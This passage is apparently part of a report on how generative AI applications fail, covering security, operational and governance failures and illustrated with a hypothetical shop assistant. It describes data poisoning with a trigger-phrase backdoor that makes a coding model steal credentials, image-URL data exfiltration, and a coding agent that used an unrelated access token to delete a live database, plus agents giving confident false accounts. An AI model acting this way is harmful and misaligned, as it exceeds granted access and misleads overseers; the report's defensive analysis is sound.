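Some providers disclosed incidents themselves. Phala said an attacker had taken over an inference server running without its full security protections and could read requests during processing. The affected requests were sent to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. Novita said a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself, which customers had not expected. Together AI also issued a notice about its coding agent. According to Faisal, the stolen samples included five of the researchers' decoy credentials.

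MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. Some of these requests were marked for zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that MiniMax has switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. MiniMax says it found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

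In these replies, several companies have now confirmed that outsiders or other firms could read prompts, which supports the main finding. The replies also show that the exposures had different causes. An application's owner could have asked every supplier about data retention, received honest answers, and still missed an unprotected server or a routing error.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that shape an application's answers. The attacker can alter the training or fine-tuning data, which changes the model itself, or the documents that the application searches.

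Unlike an indirect injection, a poisoned document need not contain an instruction. A false refund policy in the shop's document collection would be enough. The assistant would give a wrong answer and correctly cite a document for it, so the mistake would look to the operator like a paperwork error. OWASP has a separate entry for weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the lists of numbers that many document searches use to match a question with relevant text.

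A poisoned model can be much harder to detect. The security firm ProjectDiscovery altered a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, for less than $50. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that when the firm ran the model in a coding agent, it behaved normally unless a request contained one trigger phrase, which made it steal credentials. A tester who didn't know the phrase could run thousands of ordinary requests and find nothing.

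*When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack* (Mehta, 2026) lists compromised updates among the ways an attacker can undermine a trusted model. A company that downloads a model should therefore know where each new version came from, as well as how the first one performed in tests.

### Exposure of hidden context

A model's input usually includes text that the user is not meant to see. The best-known example is the system prompt, but retrieved documents and tool descriptions can also be sensitive. The model can leak this material by repeating it in an ordinary reply.

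The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on its content. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07* describes the risk as much lower when the prompt contains only general guidance or public information, though even this can help an attacker understand the application. The risk is serious when the prompt contains a password or confidential business rules. For example, if the shop's prompt said that refunds under $20 need no check, a customer who learned this could file any number of claims for $19.

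An operator can search replies for passages copied from the system prompt, but a simple search would miss a paraphrase or a translation. The first visible sign of a leak may be a change in how people behave. In *AI Security for Executives Part 7*, Allegrezza imagines a bank whose fraud department notices approvals of small loans, all under $2,000, running at three times the normal level. Someone who learned a leaked rule might plausibly exploit it this way.

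Allegrezza advises keeping secrets out of the model's input and putting permission checks in ordinary software, where the model's decisions can't change them. The shop's refund rules could then become public without anyone being able to break them.

### Unsafe handling of outputs

Unsafe output handling means that a program uses an LLM's output without checking it first. For example, a browser may display the text as a web page, a database may run it as a query, or an operating system may execute it as a command.

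Willison describes a common way to steal data through chat windows that load images automatically. An attacker who can influence the model's reply may get it to include an image whose web address contains private data. The user's browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The user might see a small or broken picture, and the operator might see no tool call because the browser sent the data.

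The leak happens in the display code, and the developer can stop it there even if injection put the bad text in the reply. Web developers already distrust what users type, and they need to treat a model's output the same way, since a user or a web page may have shaped it. For the shop, this means checking an order number or a refund amount from the model before it reaches the payment system.

### Uncontrolled consumption

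Every request to an LLM uses computing time, which costs money. OWASP calls excessive, uncontrolled use "unbounded consumption." Someone can cause it by sending huge numbers of requests, or very long ones, through the public chat box, or by using a stolen access key. An agent can also cause it without an attacker by repeating the same steps over and over.

*Your AI isn't safe* (Jordan and Baubonis, 2025) describes a junior developer at a financial startup who copied an access key into a public code repository. Within hours, other people had found the key and were trading it. The company had lost thousands of dollars by the time it noticed the jump in usage. Jordan and Baubonis call the story a composite of events from early 2025, so it illustrates the pattern but isn't a documented incident.

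Some owners put AI endpoints online without any access control. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the remaining 36,000 or so may have had other protection, but a stranger could use the model on any open endpoint at the owner's expense.

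This failure is easier to see than the others because it appears on the bill. A limit on each user's requests and a cap on total spending will contain it even if nobody knows the cause. It can also contribute to other failures. According to Cornelißen, Dragos found that some of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A company whose key is stolen may therefore be paying for a service that leaks another company's prompts.

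### Planning for a model that someone will fool

A developer can't test every possible input, but can list the tools and data available to an application. It is therefore safer to assume that someone will fool the model, and to limit what it can access.

Risk identification therefore involves asking what a fooled model could do, as well as whether anyone could fool it. The shop's team can write down the worst call the model could make with each tool. The order-lookup tool might expose every customer's address, and the refund tool might pay out as much as the payment system allows. The team can then look at combinations of tools, since reading orders and sending email are each fairly safe alone but together let an attacker take data out.

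These questions also help reviewers find risks they would miss by asking about users. A reviewer who asks what the internal email summariser reads and what it can do afterwards will identify emails from outsiders first.

Raising the assistant's refund limit calls for a new review, as adding a tool does, because a higher limit makes a successful attack more harmful even if the model and its test scores stay the same.

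Limiting what the model can access helps less with the leaks that Dragos found, because those prompts leaked from the companies that handled them, not from a model that had been fooled. For those risks, the team needs a second list of every company that receives a prompt and what the prompt contains. The shop may not be able to find out who is behind its provider, but it can stop sending card numbers and passwords, and it can plant its own canary tokens in test requests.

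## Operational failures

In ordinary use, a server may run out of memory, an engineer may enter a wrong setting, or the model may give a false answer to an honest question. Some of these failures produce an error message. Others are visible only to the person who gets the bad answer, who may not notice the error.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, April 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft services such as Azure OpenAI, through which other companies rent access to models. It uses Microsoft's database of cloud incidents, which includes engineers' notes on what caused each one and how they dealt with it. An incident in this database is any service problem with a ticket, whether or not it harmed anyone.

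The researchers built two datasets. The larger one has hundreds of thousands of incidents, found by searching for AI services by name and for words such as "GPT" in ticket titles. They used it to study how Microsoft detected incidents and how long it took to deal with them. The smaller one has only high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause, excluding false alarms. They read these incidents one by one to find the symptoms, causes and fixes. For comparison, they collected an equal number of incidents from other cloud services.

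Two researchers labelled the smaller dataset by hand. They drew up categories from 40% of the incidents, checked on another 20% whether they needed new ones, and measured their agreement on the remaining 40% with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of incidents on which the two labellers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The labellers scored 0.921 for symptoms, 0.930 for causes and 0.893 for fixes. These scores are very high, but the researchers did several rounds of labelling and reported the best one, so a fresh pair of labellers would probably agree somewhat less. They also labelled each incident with only its most prominent symptom and cause, even if it had several.

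| | Share of incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptom** | | |
| Degraded performance | 49.8% | A whole service, or one of its interfaces, slows down or fails |
| Deployment failure | 35.7% | A model, its computing resources or a fine-tuning job does not start |
| Invalid output | 14.5% | Poor answers; a filter that passes harmful text or blocks harmless text |
| **Cause** | | |
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out GPUs (the chips that run the models); network and storage faults |
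| Configuration | 24.5% | Too few copies of a model running; settings that conflict after an update |
| Code | 21.5% | Software that accepts badly formatted data or ignores an error |
| Customer usage | 14.1% | Badly built queries that overload the service |
| Operator error | 12.7% | Expired credentials; outdated software components |

The dataset includes only incidents that somebody noticed and Microsoft rated as severe, so the 14.5% for invalid output is not an estimate of the share of all failures that are wrong answers. If the shop's assistant gave one customer the wrong refund deadline, for example, nobody at Microsoft would open a ticket.

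Engineers often restored service without repairing the fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because writing and releasing a fix takes time. Rolling back to an earlier version resolved 15.2%, and another 19.7% cleared up on their own. A fault may therefore remain after its ticket is closed and cause the same failure again.

### Why monitors miss so much

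A monitor is a program that measures something about a service, such as its response time, and raises an alarm when that measurement crosses a threshold. One monitor in the Microsoft study raised an alarm if, in an hour, more than 4% of calls failed. Monitors did worse on generative AI services than on other services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
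| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Time to mitigate is how long it takes to stop an incident's effects. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish real times, so only the ratio is informative. Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long. (The paper also gives a figure of 1.83, which doesn't match its own averages.)

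More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms, so adjusting the thresholds can't solve both problems. The AI services seem to have needed different kinds of monitors. They had 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74.4 for other services, and many were adapted from monitors for older types of service. Users, rather than monitors, often spotted invalid outputs.

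Incidents that people report also tend to take longer to resolve. A monitor's ticket usually includes the name of the failing service and may link to a troubleshooting guide. Engineers sent 90.7% of monitors' tickets to the right team at the first attempt, compared with 85.7% of people's reports.

Part of the gap between AI and other services may exist because the AI services are newer. Nearly half (45.9%) of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and new services of any kind tend to have immature monitoring. The study doesn't separate this effect from the difficulty of monitoring a model's answers.

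### What the figures leave out

All the incidents come from one company, Microsoft, and occurred in cloud services rather than finished applications. The shop's assistant depends on such a service, but it also has a system prompt, a document search and a refund tool, any of which can fail while the cloud service is working. The data end in early 2024. Microsoft withheld the absolute numbers, so readers cannot calculate how often a service failed per million requests.

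*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a Microsoft study, analysed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs models. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and carries out requests. Timeouts were the most common problem there, followed by exhausted resources. Monitors or other automatic checks caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before customers reported them.

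In the older study, monitors reported 61.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer study covers a different range of services and only severe incidents, so the difference may not reflect progress.

The newer study also provides almost no evidence of how often applications give fluent but false answers. In all 156 incidents, the web server's reply carried an error status code, but a fluent false answer normally arrives with a success code.

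*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers faults in the applications themselves, using categories checked with 145 practitioners. Typical faults occur when software misreads the model's structured output, a tool call fails, or the program handles an error badly. One cause is mismatched data formats. For example, the shop's model might write a refund as "20 dollars" when the payment system accepts only a number. Both work correctly on their own, so testing each separately would miss the fault.

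### One bad answer with several possible causes

An operational failure can put a nonsensical word in the middle of a reply to a customer. Chen and colleagues report that a faulty GPU can process a request incorrectly and produce gibberish. A wrong setting or a code bug can have the same effect, as happened at Anthropic in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults.

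The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but on 29 August a routine change to how traffic was distributed increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user might get a series of bad answers while another got none.

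The second failure began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply, so a Thai or Chinese word could appear in an English answer.

The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It had a longer history:

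1. The model's calculations run across several chips, which have to agree on the most probable token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out.
2. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.
3. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
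4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, losing the leading token would leave the program to choose among tokens with a combined probability of only 0.363.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It made the last rollback for the compiler bug on 12 September.

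Knowing which server, type of chip and software version handled a request would have helped an engineer find the fault behind a bad answer. The answer's wording would not have identified the fault. A company that rents its model usually can't see these details, but it can record the time of each request and the model version, which the provider can use to search its own records.

### Wrong answers without an error message

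OWASP calls false or misleading content from an application "misinformation". It is hard to detect because ordinary monitoring doesn't check whether an answer is true. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains that the monitoring system counts a request as a success if it returns a success code within an acceptable time.

Generative AI applications can give false answers that look correct. In a well-known early example, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

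Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, complaint or manual review, typically weeks or months later. The sample is small and comes from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, which over-represent failures that ended badly. It also includes older systems without generative AI, such as the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software. The 53% is therefore weak evidence of how often generative AI applications fail silently, but it shows that the problem is not confined to a few famous cases.

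Agents can make silent failures harder to notice because they describe their own work. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studied user-reported bugs in how models interact with the software around them. Some of these bugs are hard to detect because the agent's reply is fluent and internally consistent. One way to find them is to compare the steps the agent describes with the record of its tool calls.

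### How a false statement becomes a wrong action

A person who reads a false statement may doubt it, but software usually doesn't check whether it's true. If the shop's model mistakenly treats an order as having arrived broken, it can still produce a valid call to the refund tool. The payment system verifies the order number and the amount, then issues the refund.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traced a case like this through a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026. Every night, the agent looked for themes in about 290 notes and sent its user a digest. One night it went wrong as follows:

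1. A note contained a malformed character, which made the program crash while it was writing a request to the model.
2. The incomplete request produced an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the message to the channel that the next program read for data, so the program stored it as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. A second request asked the model to find themes in the stored findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no crisis.
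5. The software sent the analysis to the user as a normal digest.

No alarm went off, and all the tests passed. The most important fix was one redirection in the code that kept log messages out of the data. Instructing the model not to make things up might also have helped, but the model would still have received error messages instead of notes.

In another case, a system alert ended up in the agent's chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

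Wu documented 22 silent failures over about eight weeks. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. That share is weak evidence about tests in general, because Wu included only failures that automated checks had missed. Wu also runs the system, and an AI model drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages because each has a public account of its causes.

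The harm from a mistake depends on what the software acting on the model's output can do. In November 2026, an investor's shopping agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to an order, although eggs were not on his list. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent first suggested it had misread a line on the list, then could give no reason when told there was no such line. The extra eggs were a minor problem, but the same kind of mistake in a company's purchasing system could be expensive.

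A much more serious case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. As with the refund tool, the command was valid, and nothing between the agent and the storage stopped it.

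Having a person review a model's advice before acting on it helps only if that person checks the advice. Amazon says that one of its recent outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over how much AI contributed to the company's outages. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI.

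### Failures in WhatsApp's coding system

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) is WhatsApp's account of 25 months using its own AI coding system, which proposes changes to the company's software. Engineers accepted more than 3,000 of these changes in that time. The paper identifies four main categories of failure from incidents in production: context misinterpretation, subtle logic errors, unintended side effects and hallucinated solutions.

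The paper gives neither counts nor detailed definitions for these categories, but an example from the shop shows how they might differ. Suppose an engineer asks a coding system to extend the refund deadline from 30 to 60 days:

- **Context misinterpretation:** it changes the deadline for exchanges instead.
- **Subtle logic error:** it counts the 60 days from the order date, when the policy counts from delivery.
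- **Unintended side effect:** the change also reopens claims that staff have already rejected.
- **Hallucinated solution:** the new code relies on a function that doesn't exist.

The missing function would probably stop the program from running, so the shop would notice quickly. The other three could pass basic checks. Mao and colleagues warn that generated code can look valid but contain logic that fails only under particular conditions. They recommend extensive testing, a record of where each change came from, and a way to undo changes.

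Some of this work needed human correction. In one task at WhatsApp, the system proposed 632 changes to remove an unsafe programming library. Engineers accepted 252 without edits and 312 after modifying them, mostly in minor ways such as formatting. They abandoned the other 68, including 52 that they considered beyond saving. These figures don't include faults that the reviewers missed.

Some reviewers approved AI-generated changes on the assumption that they did not affect how the program behaved, even when behavioral changes were listed in the description. Mao and colleagues say they observed equal bug rates in AI-generated and human-written code, but they publish no figures to support this.

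### Failures after an update

Changes meant to improve an application can also make it worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026.

| Change | Purpose | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
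| 26 March: clear old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster restarts | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | 10 April |
| 16 April: length limits in the system prompt | Less wordy replies | Worse code | 20 April |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later judged to be wrong. The second contained a bug. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every later turn in the session. The agent therefore continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

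This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic added it in preparation for Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both the new model and the previous one.

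The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

A company can face the same problem without changing anything itself. Bajaj lists unannounced updates by a model's provider as a separate type of failure. If the shop's provider replaced the model, the assistant might start interpreting the same refund policy more generously. The shop's record of changes would be empty, so its engineers might waste time looking for a fault in their code.

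Small repairs to a prompt carry a similar risk. WhatsApp's engineers were tempted to fix individual cases with quick prompt changes, but these could make the system worse overall. Mao and colleagues advise measuring every change against a wider set of cases. If the shop rewrites its prompt after one mistaken refund, it should also recheck the refunds the assistant used to get right.

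## Governance failures

Someone at the shop has to decide that every new prompt requires a recheck of old refunds, and someone has to make sure the recheck happens. If either step is missed, that is a governance failure. It rarely produces a bad answer by itself, but it lets technical failures reach customers.

### Where risks arise in an organisation

*Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a January 2026 briefing by Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), lists the components of an application that can create risk. Their example is a hiring manager who asks a model to draft a job description. They held 62 interviews with data and technology executives from 41 organisations in the first half of 2025.

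| Component | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model has absorbed outdated hiring practices and biased language |
| Foundation model | It invents facts, or behaves differently after an update |
| User prompt | The manager gives too little context or pastes in confidential data |
| System prompt | Rigid legal instructions turn the advert into boilerplate |
| Output | Polished writing hides inflated or invented requirements |
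| Use | The manager posts the draft without checking it |
| Company data, if the application uses RAG | A search for salary benchmarks brings up executives' pay |
| Agents and tools | An agent posts the advert to several sites with no human check |

In the salary example, the manager already had permission to open the file but would never have found it without the document search. The search exposed an old mistake in the access rights.

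The briefing divides risks into two types. *Embedded* risks, such as flaws in the training data or changes in a supplier's update, come with the technology. A company can't remove them, but it can choose suppliers carefully, evaluate models independently and write contracts that require notice of changes. *Enacted* risks come from the company's own choices, such as which permissions to give an agent and whether to have a person check its work.

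A company should keep an inventory of its generative AI applications. For each one, the inventory should list the model, how the company maintains the system prompt, the connected data, the permitted users and uses, the points of human review, the accountable person and the permissions of any agent. The company should also assign an owner to every risk assessment and log prompts, outputs and human interventions for audit.

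All the interviewees belonged to the centre's own advisory board, and the briefing doesn't report how many of the 41 organisations had each problem. The briefing is a useful guide to where to look, but it provides no evidence that companies following its advice have fewer incidents.

### No inventory and no owner

Generative AI is cheap, easy to use and helpful for many tasks, so departments adopt it without asking a central team, and companies lose track of their applications. The inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026) found this problem in hospitals and clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The department gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools but had no way to measure how much clinicians used them for patient care. The inspectors found one clue in an app where staff shared prompts. Of its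 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

The department also could not tell which medical notes a model had written. The inspectors searched its patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the notes had no label showing that a model had written them. A shared prompt that made the model invent symptoms could have caused the same error in many clinics without anyone connecting the cases.

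An organisation can list an AI application without making anyone responsible for it. Two VA teams coordinated AI for health care without a formal relationship, and the AI lead at the department's patient-safety centre reported only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office. Similarly, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the government's approval process for AI projects ended with a tracking stage for which nobody had set roles, guidelines or deadlines.

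Without an owner, an application can drift beyond what was approved. In the January briefing, van der Meulen and colleagues describe "autonomy creep", in which an organisation gives agents one more task at a time without reconsidering who oversees them. The shop might first let its assistant look up orders, then draft refunds, then pay small ones. Each step looks minor, and nobody approves the combined permissions. Comparing the assistant's current permissions with the last signed approval would reveal any that were added since.

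### Staff using unapproved tools

Between April and August 2025, 12,000 Ontario government staff visited about 400 AI websites. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of these sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the Auditor General of Ontario counted as unsafe. The only approved generative AI site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for about 6% of staff's use of such sites. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had taken the government's voluntary course on responsible AI use.

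The main danger is that staff send personal data to a public site, which may keep it and train a model on it. Network monitoring recorded which sites staff visited and how much they sent, but not whether it included personal information, so the figures measure exposure and the number of leaks is unknown. Even Copilot Chat could lose its data protection if staff opened it in a different browser without signing in to their work account.

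In September 2024, patient information leaked at an Ontario hospital with no attacker involved. An unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded the information at a meeting, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

### Releases without the required tests

A release gate stops a new version from going live unless it passes set tests. A team can get around it by putting an application in the wrong category. The VA classed a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes as high-impact, so it had to pass tests before use. Clinicians used the chat tools for much the same job, but VA leaders compared these tools to search engines and did not require the tests. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes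 that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

A gate also fails if a bad result can't stop the release. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes, which write notes for doctors, on two simulated appointments. Of the 20 suppliers it approved, 12 had systems that recorded the wrong drug and nine had systems that invented information. Seventeen suppliers' systems missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one test.

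These suppliers could pass because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage, compared with 159 for a supplier's presence in Ontario, and neither accuracy nor security had a minimum score. A supplier could get zero for accuracy, bias and every security criterion and still earn 407 points, more than the 371 needed to pass.

Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the evaluation was old and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Doctors may get better notes today, but that doesn't excuse a process that approved the earlier systems despite their results. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also noted how fast the tools change and concluded that the tools need regular evaluation.

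### Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach

On 25 April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses in a marketing mailing. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reports the findings of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator. The incident was the first AI-related breach reported to the commission.

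An employee asked a generative AI tool to write a program that would send a mass email in batches, but did not tell it to hide recipients' addresses from one another. The program sent each message to 1,000 customers at a time, so each customer could see up to 999 other people's addresses. The correct program would have differed only in the placement of a couple of brackets.

The breach came from AI-written code. No generative model handled the addresses or sent the emails, and the commission found no malfunction in the AI tool, so testing a chatbot's answers would not have prevented the breach.

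The employee tested the program only by checking its activity logs and did not read the test email. The company had no second person to review the work and no policy on using generative AI, which it was using in its operations for the first time.

To catch the fault, a release rule would have had to cover any AI-written program that handles personal data, even a short script for a single mailing. It would also have had to require someone to send the email to at least two dummy accounts in the same batch and read what arrived. A test with one account would have missed the fault, because the only visible address would have been the recipient's own.

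The company now requires at least two employees to check any bulk mailing before it is sent. It has also promised an independent technical review of AI-written code involving personal data, tests with dummy accounts, and an automatic block on mass emails with several addresses in one field. The block is probably the strongest of these measures because it works even when both employees make the same mistake.

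These promises are part of a voluntary undertaking that the commission accepted on 2 September. According to the PDPC, an undertaking lets an organisation that may have broken the law fix the immediate breach and any wider weaknesses.

### Supplier promises that nobody verifies

Supply Ontario let suppliers of AI scribes attest that they met its mandatory requirements instead of submitting evidence. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved suppliers provided no independent security audit or certification, and five provided no threat and privacy assessments. Evaluators also accepted suppliers' word that data stayed in Canada.

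When a supplier did send an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. Suppliers also produced their test notes offline. They had to declare the notes unedited, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Relying on unverified claims can let through weak security or, as Dragos found, ignored retention settings. An auditor can detect this failure by asking for the evidence behind each claim. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), written by doctors for Healthy Debate, treats this reliance as more important than the widely reported hallucinations. That seems right, since a buyer that accepts claims without evidence will have the same problem with its next product.

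Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and now requires annual audit reports in its AI scribe contracts. It rejected the advice to give security and accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements already covered them, though suppliers had certified their own compliance with those requirements.

A company that buys an application keeps some responsibility for it. MLex's *Singapore details PDPA obligations across generative AI lifecycle* (2026) reports that Singapore's new guidelines give separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers.

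### Late notice to those affected

An organisation may notify people late because it has not noticed the failure, cannot identify whose data was involved, or has nobody responsible for telling them. Notion, for example, had to wait for its supplier to work out the extent of the breach. Bee Cheng Hiang, despite its weak controls, told the regulator within two days.

Ontario's privacy commissioner received a report of the hospital's September 2024 breach in December. The Auditor General of Ontario does not say when the hospital discovered it, so the delay may have been in detection or in reporting. Better logs would help the hospital detect breaches sooner, and putting a named person in charge of reporting would help it give notice sooner. Whatever the legal deadline, late notice can increase the harm, because people can't change a leaked password or ask someone to delete a file until they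 know about the breach.

### Whether governance checks are worth the delay

One objection to governance is that it slows useful work and produces paperwork without improving safety. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a March 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, provides an example based on interviews with 17 leaders at "FinCo", a pseudonym for a global financial firm.

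FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools in late 2022. The firm responded with an AI policy that took almost a year to write and was out of date when finished. Regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones. A low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Staff needed permission from the legal team and a committee even to use FinGPT, an internal tool the firm had built for safe experiments. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before.

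Ontario's purchasing process also supports the objection. Its scored stage had 51 requirements, yet it approved systems that recorded the wrong drug.

Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that governance should be the minimum needed to manage the risk. They describe a highly regulated organisation that lets teams with low-risk projects go ahead with approved tools. Medium-risk projects use platforms with built-in controls, and only high-risk ones need full committee review. The organisation later checks whether a project's risk has changed. Van der Meulen and colleagues also recommend tracking how long decisions take alongside the number of incidents.

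This is a sensible response, but little evidence yet shows that it makes applications safer. The briefing gives no incident counts for FinCo and no results from its redesign. Earlier research by the same centre found that organisations with well-developed minimal policies halved the time they needed for complex decisions, but that finding doesn't show that their applications were safer.

Ontario's experience also suggests that slow approval is not the only reason staff use unapproved tools. The government had made Copilot Chat available to everyone, but staff still mostly used other tools. The ministry responsible says that since the audit it has blocked high-risk sites and run more education sessions, and that Copilot Chat has reached about 23,000 monthly users. The auditors have not verified these claims.

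The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows the risk of too little oversight. One of its leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) that the guidance was to minimise bureaucratic oversight and delegate risk management to the lowest reasonable level. The government memo containing that guidance also required safeguards proportionate to the risk, which the VA's chat tools lacked. The OIG identified a danger to patients but did not document a case of harm.

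Some checks take very little effort. Bee Cheng Hiang's employee could have found the fault by sending a test email to two accounts and opening it. The shop could let staff reword the assistant's greeting without committee approval, provided the new version passes an automatic check on past refund cases. The committee could then focus on decisions such as raising the refund limit.

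## What manual review and ad hoc testing miss

The quickest way to check the shop's assistant is to type in a few questions and read the answers. This is ad hoc testing if the tester has no stored set of inputs, no pass mark and no record that would let someone repeat the test. Manual review is broader and can be careful and well documented. The two often go together but have different weaknesses. Ad hoc testers don't record information they could have kept, while even the most careful reviewers can read only a limited number of answers.

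### How teams check their applications

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use, and report that 74% rely on human checking, 52% use a model as a grader and 42% use rules.

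These percentages are based on 31 people rather than 86, because every question was optional, and they stand for 23, 16 and 13 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share for human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers say respondents probably skew towards their own professional networks. People could also choose several methods, so the answers don't support the paper's statement that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation.

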